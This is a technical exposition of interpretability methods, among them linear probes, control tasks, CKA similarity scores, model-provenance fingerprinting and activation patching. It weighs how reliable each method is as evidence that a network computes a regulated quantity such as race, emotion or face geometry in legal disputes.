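A probe's accuracy means little until it is compared with guessing, which here means always giving the most common label. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel et al., 2020) trained linear probes on BERT, an early language model. A probe for names of people, places and the like was right for 93.5% of words, but guessing would have been right for 86.1%. A probe for the beginnings of phrases was right for only 85.1%, but it improved on guessing by much more, because guessing would have been right for only 59.3%. Many researchers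 instead report the AUC, which is the chance that the probe ranks a random example with the property above a random example without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

A high score on new clips shows that the layer encodes happiness, or something that accompanies happiness in these clips. It doesn't show that the network learned to extract happiness during training, or that later layers use it.

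### Probes that learn the task themselves

If a layer preserves its whole input, a flexible probe can compute the quantity from it, so the probe's success is almost no evidence that the network computes the quantity itself.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a check for this. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict parts of speech from the activations of the language model ELMo, using 45 tags such as "singular noun". They then gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag and trained the same probes to predict those tags. A probe can do well on this *control task* only by memorising which word has which tag. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

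| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Non-linear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Non-linear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large non-linear probe was a tenth of a point more accurate than the linear one on the real task and more than 21 points more accurate on the meaningless task. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. ELMo's first layer had slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because a probe could identify individual words more easily from the first layer.

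The equivalent for a camera system that films the same forty workers every day would be to give each worker a random label. If a probe can predict these labels on new days, it can recognise the workers, and some of its success at predicting happiness may come from having learned which workers are usually cheerful.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapted control tasks to probes that predicted success from activations recorded at different positions in a language model's written reasoning. Success rates differed between positions, so a probe could score well just by detecting the position. The control shuffled the real labels within each position, so detecting the position gave the real probes no advantage over it. All 50 probes scored higher than the shuffled version, by an average of 0.28 AUC for one language model and 0.26 for another.

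*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random tags in control tasks don't resemble language, since "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same tag in the control. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task fell substantially when the network had random weights. Control accuracy therefore depends on the network as well as on the probe's ability to memorise, so selectivity doesn't cleanly separate the two.

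*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation "genuinely encodes" the property. That inference is too strong for legal purposes, because a happiness probe that responds only to smiles could also have high selectivity.

### Information the network does not need

Networks also encode information that doesn't help with their task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They trained some networks only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense never varied and couldn't help with the task. They trained other networks on the same number of ordinary pairs.

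A probe then classified new sentences as past or present tense, a task where guessing would be right half the time. For one design, the probe was right 82.8% of the time on the network trained only on the past tense and 82.9% of the time on the ordinary one. An auditor could not have told from these results which network had any use for tense.

Much of this information came from the lists of numbers the networks started with, one for each word, which an earlier program had learned from other text. When Ravichander and colleagues trained the same design on the full set of pairs but started from random numbers, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. A lender that builds a credit model on a purchased language model could likewise inherit whatever that model encodes about the ethnic associations of names.

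Even without this inheritance, networks retained some useless information. In an artificial task, networks had to determine whether two strings began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted the letter "c" at random into half the strings. A probe could detect the "c" well above chance, although smaller networks retained less information about it.

A network may also use a quantity at a different layer from the one where a probe reads it best. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) studied how a language model infers its user's expertise. A probe read this best at layer 8, but interventions began to affect the model's behaviour only near layer 36. The study covered one model and 28 base conversations, so the exact gap may not generalise. Even so, an auditor who probes every layer and picks the highest score could be wrong to present that layer as the place where the system makes its inference.

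### Untrained networks and the dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found spots in its brain that appeared active. They had run many statistical tests without correcting for the number of tests. If a researcher tests 1,000 irrelevant measurements at the usual 5% threshold, about 50 will look significant by chance.

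*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeated the dead salmon experiment with a BERT model whose weights were random. The model processed 300 sentences from film reviews, and the analysis looked for correlations between sentiment and the main directions in which each layer's activations varied. Several correlations were significant at the 5% level. A standard correction for multiple tests would remove them, but probes could still predict sentiment from an untrained network, because words such as "awful" carry sentiment and random layers preserve much of the information about which words are in the sentence.

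The paper sorts interpretability failures into four types:

- *Estimation error*: the result reflects luck in the sample, or a missing correction for multiple tests.
- *Misspecification*: even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly, as when a researcher uses a linear probe on a quantity that the network stores non-linearly.
- *Non-identifiability*: incompatible explanations fit equally well, like the two experts' accounts of the lender's model.
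- *Mismatch between measurement and claim*: a researcher measures whether a probe can decode a quantity and reports that the network computes it.

The salmon experiment combines estimation error with a mismatch between the evidence and the claim. An expert who testifies that a hiring system "infers emotion" because a probe reached 85% accuracy repeats that mismatch, even if they did the statistics carefully.

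The paper's remedy is a *randomised control*. The researcher makes $B$ copies of the network with fresh random weights, trains a probe on each copy in the same way, and calculates

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of untrained copies that score at least as high as the real network}}{B + 1}$$

With 100 copies, of which three match the real network, $\hat{p}$ is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty copies are just enough to reach the 5% threshold, but only if none matches the real network.

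Probes for sentiment beat guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but no layer did significantly better than the control, 100 untrained copies of the network. Probes for parts of speech beat the control only in the middle layers. A third experiment used Pythia-160m, a small language model, to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Here the copies kept the trained word embeddings and had random weights only in the layers after them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. Passing them through the random layers reduced this to about 38%, while passing them through the trained layers increased it slightly. By the final layer, the trained network was clearly ahead.

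This comparison suits laws that depend on whether a system extracts a quantity. If a probe recovers the geometry of a face much more easily from the trained network than from untrained copies, the case for calling the computation a "scan of face geometry" is stronger. If the probe recovers it no more easily from the trained network, the claimant has shown little more than that the photograph contained the geometry.

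A network can beat the control without using the quantity. The control also can't separate happiness from smiling if training made both easier to read, and it doesn't resolve non-identifiability, which the paper describes as the deeper problem. A network that fails to beat the control may still contain the information, since it may have been easy to read before training. Randomising all the weights tests for anything learned in training, while randomising all but the word embeddings tests only for what the later layers add.

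### Correlated quantities

*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a probe can rely on a correlated quantity even when the quantity it is meant to detect is enough for perfect accuracy. This happens because standard training methods favour a wide margin, which means placing the boundary between the two answers far from the examples.

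For example, suppose a layer has two activations, one for gender (positive for women) and one for profession (positive for nurses, negative for engineers).

| Person | Gender | Profession | Distance from boundary, using gender only | Distance from boundary, using both equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| David | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Emma | 3 | −1 | 3 | 1.41 |
| Frank | −3 | 1 | 3 | 1.41 |

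A probe that reads only the gender activation classifies all four people correctly, but Clara and David are just 1 unit from its boundary. A probe that adds the gender and profession activations also classifies everyone correctly, and everyone is at least 1.41 units from its boundary. Training therefore selects this second probe, so the "gender probe" uses profession as much as gender. Measuring its accuracy on these four people would not show this.

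*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) shows the effect of such shortcuts in probes that detect harmful requests to language models. On an independent set of prompts, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful. A decision threshold set on one dataset also did not carry over to another.

*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports better results with probes for incorrect medical answers. AUC fell by only about 0.03 when the medical specialty changed and by about 0.10 when the style of language changed. But performance fell unevenly when the questions came from a different collection, and the paper does not recommend relying on the probes alone as a safety check.

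For the emotion ban, an auditor can test the probe on clips in which smiles don't match happiness, such as polite smiles from unhappy people. If the probe classifies these people as happy, it is probably detecting the smile, which testing only on ordinary clips would not reveal.

### When a probe finds nothing

A probe may fail only because the researcher looked for the wrong pattern. *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024) tried to read numbers from language models with linear probes. The estimates correlated strongly with the true values, but at every layer the probes recovered the exact number less than half the time. The paper suggested that the models might store numbers non-linearly or imprecisely.

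Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, found strong evidence for the non-linear explanation. Most of the models they studied represent a number through a set of waves, somewhat as a clock represents the hour by the position of its hand. No weighted sum of the hand's horizontal and vertical coordinates gives the hour all the way round the dial, but anyone who knows how a clock works can read the hour exactly. A probe designed for waves recovered the numbers from the models' word embeddings with near-perfect accuracy. Its accuracy was zero when the researchers shuffled the embeddings, so it relied on information in the embeddings and had not just learned the task itself.

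The new probe also had a false negative. It did poorly on OLMo 2 32B, which got only 0.05% of additions wrong and so presumably represents numbers accurately in some other form. Kadlčík and colleagues could design their probe because earlier research had already found the waves, but an auditor looking for a representation of race or sadness has no such research to work from.

A probe's accuracy also depends on its training examples. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) extended the wave probe to later layers and ordinary text, where it was usually more than 90% accurate. Probes trained on artificial sums did much worse on ordinary text, but probes trained on ordinary text worked on both. The researchers treat a probe's accuracy as a lower bound on how accurately the layer represents the number.

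A probe that does no better than chance shows that the model isn't using the information only if the probe could have read that information in any form. Elazar and colleagues drew this conclusion without the condition. If a lender's expert reports that a linear probe couldn't predict applicants' race, the expert has ruled out only a linear encoding, and only for the applicants tested. The negative result is stronger if more flexible probes also fail, but those probes are the most likely to learn the task themselves, so each one needs its own control. Flexibility also doesn't always help. In the medical study, a non-linear probe did not do meaningfully better than a linear one.

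### Removing the quantity

A probe cannot show that a network uses a quantity, so researchers often follow it with an experiment. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) lists this follow-up among its proposed guidelines for auditing interpretability research. An obvious choice is to delete the quantity from the activations and see whether the network gets worse at its task.

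Elazar and colleagues called their version *amnesic probing*. They trained a linear probe, deleted the directions it relied on, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common label. Then they had BERT predict words from the altered activations. They ran two controls. In the first, they deleted the same number of random directions. In the second, they supplied the correct labels for the deleted property, retrained the later part of the model, and checked whether its performance recovered.

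Deleting information about broad parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) from BERT's activations lowered its accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while deleting random directions lowered it only to 89.7%. BERT therefore seemed to use parts of speech. Deleting information about where phrases begin barely changed BERT's accuracy (94.0% before and 94.2% after), although a probe had read this information with 85.1% accuracy. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much deleting the property affected BERT's accuracy.

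*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for three of the properties and found problems with the deletion step. In two cases, deleting random directions did more damage than deleting the property, so the test gave no evidence about whether BERT uses the property. For grammatical relations, the original method needed 779 deletions and left BERT with 8.7% accuracy. A more precise method, which makes one deletion for each of the 41 types of relation, left it with 79.5%, compared with 94.0% for random deletions. BERT does seem to use grammatical relations, but the apparent size of the effect depends heavily on the deletion method.

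Deletion can also make a model appear to use gender when it doesn't. Suppose a job-matching model uses only the profession activation in the example of Clara and David. An auditor deletes the direction found by the "gender probe", which is an equal mix of gender and profession. Clara's and David's profession values both drop to 0, so the model can no longer tell the nurse from the engineer. Its accuracy falls, and the auditor concludes that it used gender. Retraining the model with the correct gender labels would not expose the mistake. In this group, the retrained model could work out each person's profession from their gender and the remaining activations, so its accuracy would recover as it would if gender were the information it had lost. Kumar and colleagues identified this weakness in amnesic probing.

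The opposite mistake is to delete too little, as many researchers do when they remove only the single direction that their probe found. Jiang (2026) points out in *Refit the Probe* that a network may store the same quantity twice, for example as $h = (y, y)$. Deleting the first copy disables the original probe, but a new probe can read the second copy perfectly. In every case Jiang checked, a new probe recovered the original accuracy after the deletion.

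Jiang's experiments used small networks trained on tasks such as *parity*, tracking whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. On parity and one other task, deleting a single direction removed at most 4.9% of the networks' performance above chance. Repeated deletion, as in amnesic probing, removed between 78% and 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and network type, while deleting the same number of random directions removed at most 3.9%. The single-direction test had therefore made essential information look irrelevant. A lender could make the same error by deleting one "race direction", seeing no change in its credit scores and concluding that the model doesn't use race. Training a new probe after the deletion takes little compute and can catch this error.

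Even a thorough deletion might leave the quantity behind in non-linear form. In one of Jiang's parity runs, 23 deletions reduced a new linear probe's accuracy to 51.4%, close to chance, but the network still solved the task as well as before. The answer was presumably still there in a form the probe could not detect. Some methods hide a quantity from one kind of non-linear probe, but another kind may still recover it. If a lender's scores stay the same after race is deleted, the lender has therefore shown that they do not depend on race in the form a linear probe detects, but they might still depend on it in another form.

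## Similarity scores: comparing a network with a reference computation

A *similarity score* requires a reference system that is known to compute the regulated quantity, rather than the labelled examples a probe requires. To examine a face recognition network, an expert could write a program that finds the eyes, nose and chin and calculates the distances between them. The expert would run the program and the network on the same 500 photographs and measure how similar the program's representations are to the network's. If the score is high, the expert might argue that the network also scans face geometry.

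This approach suits some laws better than others. An ordinary program can measure a face, but nobody knows how to write one that is certain to infer sadness. For the emotion ban, the reference would therefore have to be another trained network, and the expert would first have to show what that network computes.

### How the scores work

The reference program might produce 10 numbers for each photograph while a layer of the network produces 512, with no indication of which of the 512 should match which of the 10. *Representational similarity analysis* (RSA), a method from neuroscience, avoids the need to match them by comparing pairs of inputs within each system. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (Cui, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes a version in which a researcher calculates the distance between the first system's numbers for each pair of inputs,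 does the same for the second system, and correlates the two lists of distances.

Suppose the reference program puts photographs A and B 2 units apart, B and C 8 units apart, and A and C 10 units apart. In the network, the corresponding distances are 1.1, 4.0 and 5.0. Both sets of distances have the same order, so their rank correlation is 1, the highest possible value.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced the most common score for neural networks, *linear centred kernel alignment* (CKA):

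$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\mathsf T} X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\mathsf T} X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^{\mathsf T} Y \rVert_F}$$

- $X$ is a table of the reference system's numbers, with a row for each input and a column for each feature. $Y$ is the same kind of table for the network's activations.
- "Centred" means that the researcher first subtracts each column's average from that column.
- $X^{\mathsf T}$ is $X$ with its rows and columns swapped. Each entry of $Y^{\mathsf T} X$ then measures how strongly one feature of the network varies together with one feature of the reference.
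- $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of all the squared entries.

CKA is 0 if no feature of one system varies with any feature of the other. It is 1 if the two tables match after a rotation and a uniform change of scale. Stretching some features more than others can change the score, so features that vary a lot count for more. Kornblith and colleagues chose this property because they proved that a score that stays the same under every reversible linear change can't distinguish between representations once there are at least as many independent features as inputs.

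### A near-perfect score without the quantity

Suppose the reference system represents each photograph by two uncorrelated features: the angle of the head, with a variance of 100, and the distance between the eyes, with a variance of 1. The regulated quantity is the distance between the eyes. The network represents only the angle of the head. The number of photographs cancels out, which leaves

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{100^2}{\sqrt{100^2 + 1^2} \times 100} \approx 0.99995$$

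| Reference represents | Network represents | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Head angle and eye distance | Head angle only | 0.99995 |
| Head angle and eye distance | Eye distance only | 0.01 |
| Eye distance only | Head angle and eye distance | 0.01 |
| Both, rescaled to equal variance | Head angle only | 0.71 |

The expert could remove head angle from the reference, but then a network with both features would score 0.01, even though anyone could read the exact eye distance from its activations. Rescaling the features helps, but the network that lacks eye distance still scores 0.71. RSA has the same weakness. With squared distances and a large sample of normally distributed features, its correlation in the first case is also about 0.99995.

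Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) proved in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* that a feature's influence on CKA depends on the square of its variance. A feature with 100 times the variance of another therefore has 10,000 times the influence on the score. The paper doesn't recommend a single replacement, but angular Procrustes, which rotates one representation to fit the other as closely as possible, is more sensitive to low-variance features. In the example it gives 0.94, which is lower but would still look like strong evidence to a jury.

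In trained networks, some features probably often have much more variance than others. *Representation biases* (Lampinen et al., 2025) reports that networks tend to learn simple features before complex ones, and that the features learned first tend to dominate the representation. Training a network on the complex feature first narrowed the gap in variance, but learning order did not explain all of it. If a hiring network detects a candidate's smile and also computes a more complex estimate of their mood, a similarity score may therefore mostly reflect the smile.

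Cloos and colleagues also showed how high a similarity score can get without the relevant information. They used a program to adjust random numbers to maximize their similarity to recordings from monkeys' brains, using one score at a time. As the score rose, they checked whether a decoder could read variables of the experiment from this artificial data, such as whether the monkey was supposed to attend to the colour or the motion of some dots. For one of the five sets of recordings, CKA came close to 1 while the decoder still did worse on the artificial data than on the real recordings.

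They found no general threshold for a good score. For one set of recordings, the score at which the artificial data carried most of the task information ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1, depending on the measure. An angular Procrustes score of 0.5 might be good for that set, but another set required more than 0.8. A court therefore couldn't adopt a rule such as "0.9 means the same computation".

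### Unrelated networks that look alike

Two systems can also seem similar because they received the same inputs. Cui and colleagues made two useless image networks by adding large random changes to the weights of a trained one. The first layers of these two networks had a CKA of 0.99 when compared on 20 images. The original network and a version trained further on similar images scored only 0.95. Images that look alike tend to have similar representations in the early layers of any network, so both pairs shared a structure that came from the images.

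The correction subtracts the part of each network's similarities that the images predict. This reduced the score to 0.43 for the useless pair and 0.72 for the related pair, which puts them in the right order. An expert could also compare the reference with untrained copies of the disputed network, as in the randomised control for probes.

CKA can also be misleadingly high when there are few inputs and many activations. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured a CKA of 0.976 between two unrelated tables of random numbers, each with 200 inputs and 8,192 features. With so many features, each input resembles itself and hardly any other input, and the standard formula counts this self-resemblance as similarity between the tables. A corrected formula that leaves it out gave 0.001. The problem also occurs in practice. *Network of Theseus (like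 the ship)* (2025) reports an uncorrected CKA of 0.98 between parts of a trained language model and parts of a smaller, untrained one.

Even with the corrected formula, Tang and colleagues found scores between 0.61 and 0.80 for seven trained language models, none of which derives from another. The average was 0.69, compared with 0.46 for the same models with random weights. Training had made the models more alike, possibly because they learned from similar text. A disputed face network could likewise resemble a reference network just because both learned from similar photographs.

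Correlated features are a further problem, especially for credit. According to the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), networks may rely to different extents on features that occur together in the data, and CKA can miss the difference. In one experiment, researchers generated images in which the features no longer occurred together, and the similarity between two networks dropped drastically. If race and postcode are correlated among a lender's applicants, a model that uses only postcode could score as very similar to a reference that uses race.

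### Networks that do the same thing and score low

A low score is no better as evidence that a network doesn't compute something. Suppose a layer of a network represents only eye distance. Its developer adds head angle to that layer, with a variance of 100, but makes the next layer ignore it. The network's outputs stay the same, but the CKA between the old and new versions of the layer is 0.01. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that CKA can get arbitrarily close to zero for two networks that compute the same function.

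Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this with a trained image network in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*. They took the network's activations for 10,000 images and moved a group of those activations further from the rest without crossing any boundary between the classes. CKA fell close to zero, although one linear classifier could still sort both the original and the altered activations with more than 90% accuracy. Moving the activations for a single image could also lower CKA drastically, but only if they were moved very far.

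More worryingly for litigation, a developer can change the scores on purpose. Davari and colleagues retrained a network to change the CKA scores between its own layers while keeping its outputs. They made a grid of these scores look like a Christmas tree, a goblin or a carrot, and the network's accuracy fell from 85.9% to between 85.3% and 85.7%. A company that knew which reference an auditor would use might be able to do something similar, although the experiment did not involve an outside reference system. Davari and colleagues advise particular caution when nobody knows or controls how a model was produced, as is the case for most products that end up in court.

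A nearly perfect score on a stricter measure can be evidence of similar function, but a low score doesn't show that a defendant's network functions differently from the reference computation. With the measure in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026), as the score approached 1, two representations became practically certain to support nearly the same accuracy on a task. But representations with low scores often supported the same accuracy too.

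Researchers have built benchmarks to test which similarity measures work. *From Layers to Networks* (2026) used one called ReSi, which covers 14 network designs and 7 datasets of images, text and graphs. Each setting has networks trained from 10 random starts, which gives 45 pairs to compare. The paper compared its own measures with 24 others and notes that performance depends heavily on the task. One group of ReSi's tests checks whether similarity scores track differences in the networks' accuracy or outputs. These tests don't establish whether a score can detect a regulated quantity, because two lending models could make identical decisions even if only one of them computes race along the way.

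### Whether one model derives from another

Similarity is more useful for deciding whether a company built its model from someone else's. If a company copies a model's trained weights and continues training them, the new model keeps traces of the random weights that the original started from. We would not expect independently developed models to share those traces.

Scores based on activations are not very reliable even here. Tang and colleagues tested REEF, a method that uses CKA, on two versions of each of their seven language models. With the corrected formula, related pairs averaged 0.801 and unrelated pairs 0.646, but the ranges overlapped. One model was more similar to an unrelated model (0.685) than to its own other version (0.674). Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, tested REEF and other methods on LeaFBench, a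 benchmark of models whose origins are known. REEF was right 89.2% of the time. When they set its threshold to flag only 1% of unrelated pairs as related, it identified 63.4% of the related pairs.

A public dispute in 2025 involved a method based on weights. On 30 June, Huawei released its language model Pangu Pro MoE for anyone to download. Within days, a group called HonestAGI accused Huawei of building it from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group's paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), measured how widely the weights spread in four parts of every layer. This gave four curves for each model, which were compared across twelve models. The correlations between Pangu and Qwen ranged from 0.867 to 0.973 and averaged 0.927. Most pairs of models had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7, although some pairs within the Qwen family reached 0.9.

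Huawei's laboratory replied on 5 July that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (The Star, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen*, 2025). The accusers had also pointed to a Qwen copyright notice in Huawei's code (zhangxinyue, TMTPost, 2025). Huawei said it had used other open-source code in line with the relevant standards (Yicai Global, *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*). Someone later deleted the accusers' analysis from GitHub, The Decoder reported.

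The copyright notice is evidence about the code, which a company can reuse without reusing anyone's weights. The correlation is stronger evidence of copied weights. Yoon and colleagues found similar matches in models with a known common origin, including one that Qwen's developers had converted to the same general design as Pangu. Their method was right 99.6% of the time in Zhang and Goldstein's tests. But those tests leave out some kinds of derived model, such as pruned and upscaled ones, and twelve models are too few to show how often independent models reach 0.927. The correlation also has a possible innocent explanation, since *Analysis on distribution and clustering of weight* (2025) found that different models acquired a similar spread of weights after further training on the same data. The accusation was reasonable grounds for an investigation, but the correlation alone doesn't prove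 copying.

Zhang and Goldstein's own method deals with the problem of shared data more directly. It looks for a rotation that turns one model's word embeddings (the lists of numbers that stand for words) into the other's. For models with independent starting weights, this rotation should be random. If one model derives from the other, it should be close to a simple reordering of the numbers. The probability of a match at least this close between independent models is roughly at most

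$$p \approx n! \, e^{-c^2/2}$$

where $n$ is the length of each embedding and $c$ measures how closely the rotation matches the best reordering, with a maximum of $n$. The factor $n!$ corrects for the number of reorderings the method could have chosen.

As a test, they took a small Qwen model, discarded its word embeddings and trained new ones on about 12 billion pieces of text. With $n = 896$ and $c = 325.9$, the probability was about $10^{-20806}$. They then trained four models from two random starts and two datasets. Models with the same start matched, but sharing a dataset did not make models with different starts match. The method made no errors on LeaFBench.

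If the method's assumptions hold, such a tiny probability rules out coincidence, but not every innocent explanation. Both models might derive from a third, and the method can't show which models derive from which. Zhang and Goldstein list Pangu Pro MoE as a model of unclear origin, and they warn that their method is not designed for making direct accusations.

Proof that one model derives from another could still help in a case about a regulated quantity. If experts have established that a public face recognition model measures face geometry, and a company's product derives from that model, they have good reason to look for the same computation in the product. But further training may have changed that computation, so they would still need to intervene on the product's own activations.

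## Interventions: changing activations and observing the output

In a credit case, it often matters whether an applicant's score would have been different had their race been different. Probes and similarity scores can't establish this because they only describe the activations a network produces in normal operation. An *intervention* changes some of those activations during a run to test their effect on the output.

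Suppose a hiring network gives higher scores to cheerful candidates. It may respond to their mood, or cheerful candidates may simply give better answers. Comparing many candidates' activations with their scores would not separate these explanations. An auditor could instead take a single clip and change only the activations that seem to carry mood. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, define the effect of such a change as

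$$\text{effect} = m(x \mid z = z_1) - m(x \mid \mathrm{do}(z = z_2))$$

where $m$ measures the output on input $x$, $z$ is the internal quantity, $z_1$ is its value in normal operation, and "do" means that the auditor has set it to $z_2$. If a candidate normally scores 80, but scores 65 when the auditor sets the mood activations to a gloomy person's values, the effect is 15.

### Four techniques

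*Ablation* overwrites a group of activations with a constant, usually zero or their average over many inputs. If the hiring score changes, it depended on something in that group, but ablation doesn't show what. The same activations could carry the candidate's age or the lighting in the room as well as mood, and any of these could have affected the score.

Activation patching is more specific, because the auditor chooses how the two inputs differ. Suppose an actor records the same answers twice, once cheerfully (scoring 80) and once gloomily (scoring 50). Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the direction of the patch matters:

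- Copying the gloomy activations into the cheerful run tests necessity. If the score falls, the network needed the cheerful activations to produce the high score.
- Copying the cheerful activations into the gloomy run tests sufficiency. If the score rises, those activations were enough to restore it.

Researchers often report the second result as a share of the original gap:

$$\frac{F_{\text{patched}} - F_{\text{gloomy}}}{F_{\text{cheerful}} - F_{\text{gloomy}}}$$

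If the patch raises the gloomy score from 50 to 74, it has restored 24 of the 30 points, or 0.8.

*Steering* adds a fixed vector to the activations $h$. The vector is often the difference between the average activations on two kinds of input:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,(\mu_{\text{cheerful}} - \mu_{\text{gloomy}})$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. A higher hiring score would show that the push is sufficient to raise the score, but not that the network needs this direction or relies on it when scoring real candidates.

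*Direction removal* deletes whatever lies along one direction $v$, a vector of length 1 that usually comes from a probe:

$$h' = h - (v \cdot h)\,v$$

This tests whether the network depends on the information along $v$. Amnesic probing repeats this step many times, and both have the same weaknesses: the direction may encode something besides mood, and another copy of the information may remain.

### Activating a dormant pathway

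Patching a single direction can produce exactly the predicted output by a route that the network never normally takes. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a tiny network that copies its input $x$:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3 = x$$

The output does not depend on $h_1$. Changing $h_2$ would change the output, but $h_2$ is always 0, so the input affects the output only through $h_3$. The table shows the results of patching activations from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1.

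| Run | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1, no patch | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5, no patch | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Patch $h_3$ | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Patch $h_1$ | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Patch $h_2$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Patch an equal mix of $h_1$ and $h_2$ | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The last patch reads the difference between the inputs from $h_1$ and writes half of it into $h_2$, which the output doubles. This works as well as patching $h_3$, although neither $h_1$ nor $h_2$ contributes anything in normal operation. In a lender's model, $h_1$ could be an activation that encodes race without affecting the score, and $h_2$ could be an adjustment that never varies among real applicants. Patching a combination of the two would make race seem to drive the score. The spurious "carry the one" variable in *Parasite Features* arose in a similar way.

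Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, a language model. The model had to complete sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. A program searched one part of layer 8 for a direction that carried the order of the names. Patching this direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that has no effect on the layer's output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. Patching all the activations in the searched part of layer 8 strengthened the preference by 8%.

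A second direction, in the residual stream (the running total to which every layer adds its output), passed the same checks. Patching it reduced the preference by 140.7%, so on average the preference switched to the wrong name. The reduction was 127.5% after a similar removal and 123.6% when patching the whole residual stream at that point.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". The layer 8 patch changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They also show that the removal check can reject a correct direction. In the tiny network, $h_3$ itself overlaps with combinations that the output ignores, and removing that overlap makes the patch give 1.8 instead of 5.

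The removal check is therefore not decisive, but two other results support Makelov and colleagues. Patching the whole component did not have the predicted effect, and the search found an even more effective direction after they replaced the layer's weights with random numbers. They accept that one could also describe the layer as containing two signals that cancel, much as the postcode does in the example of Ana and Ben. Under either description, the layer as a whole contributes little to the answer on real inputs, so an expert should not present the 46.7% as evidence of a large contribution.

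### Values that real inputs never produce

Even simple patches can create activations unlike any that occur naturally. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. If a network's activations for one class fill a circle, swapping one coordinate between two points on its edge can produce a point outside the circle, 1.41 times the radius from the centre. They also measured departures from normal activations in three common intervention methods and cite experiments that multiplied feature values by up to 15.

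Such a departure is harmless for most purposes if later layers ignore it, but it can also trigger a computation that never occurs with real inputs. In another example from Grant and colleagues, a unit calculates $h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4$ and passes the result on only if it is positive, which it never is for real inputs. One input of class B has activations (0, 0, 1, 0), which give −1. Steering it towards class A adds the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The unit then gives 0.5, and this alone changes the network's decision from B to A. When they moved the steered activations back into the range of real class A inputs, the decision no longer changed.

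Ablation has a similar problem because zero has no special meaning for most activations. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place every intervention on a scale where +1 is the activation's normal value, −1 is its value on a matched input of the opposite class, and 0 is the midpoint. Suppose a mood activation is 6 in the actor's cheerful clip and 2 in the gloomy one. Setting it to zero is a dose of −2, as if the candidate were gloomier than in the gloomy clip. If the average over all clips is 5, replacing the activation with the average is a dose of +0.5, which leaves half the signal. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) cites a related argument that zeros and averages can both take a model too far from activations that really occur, which favors patching with values from other inputs.

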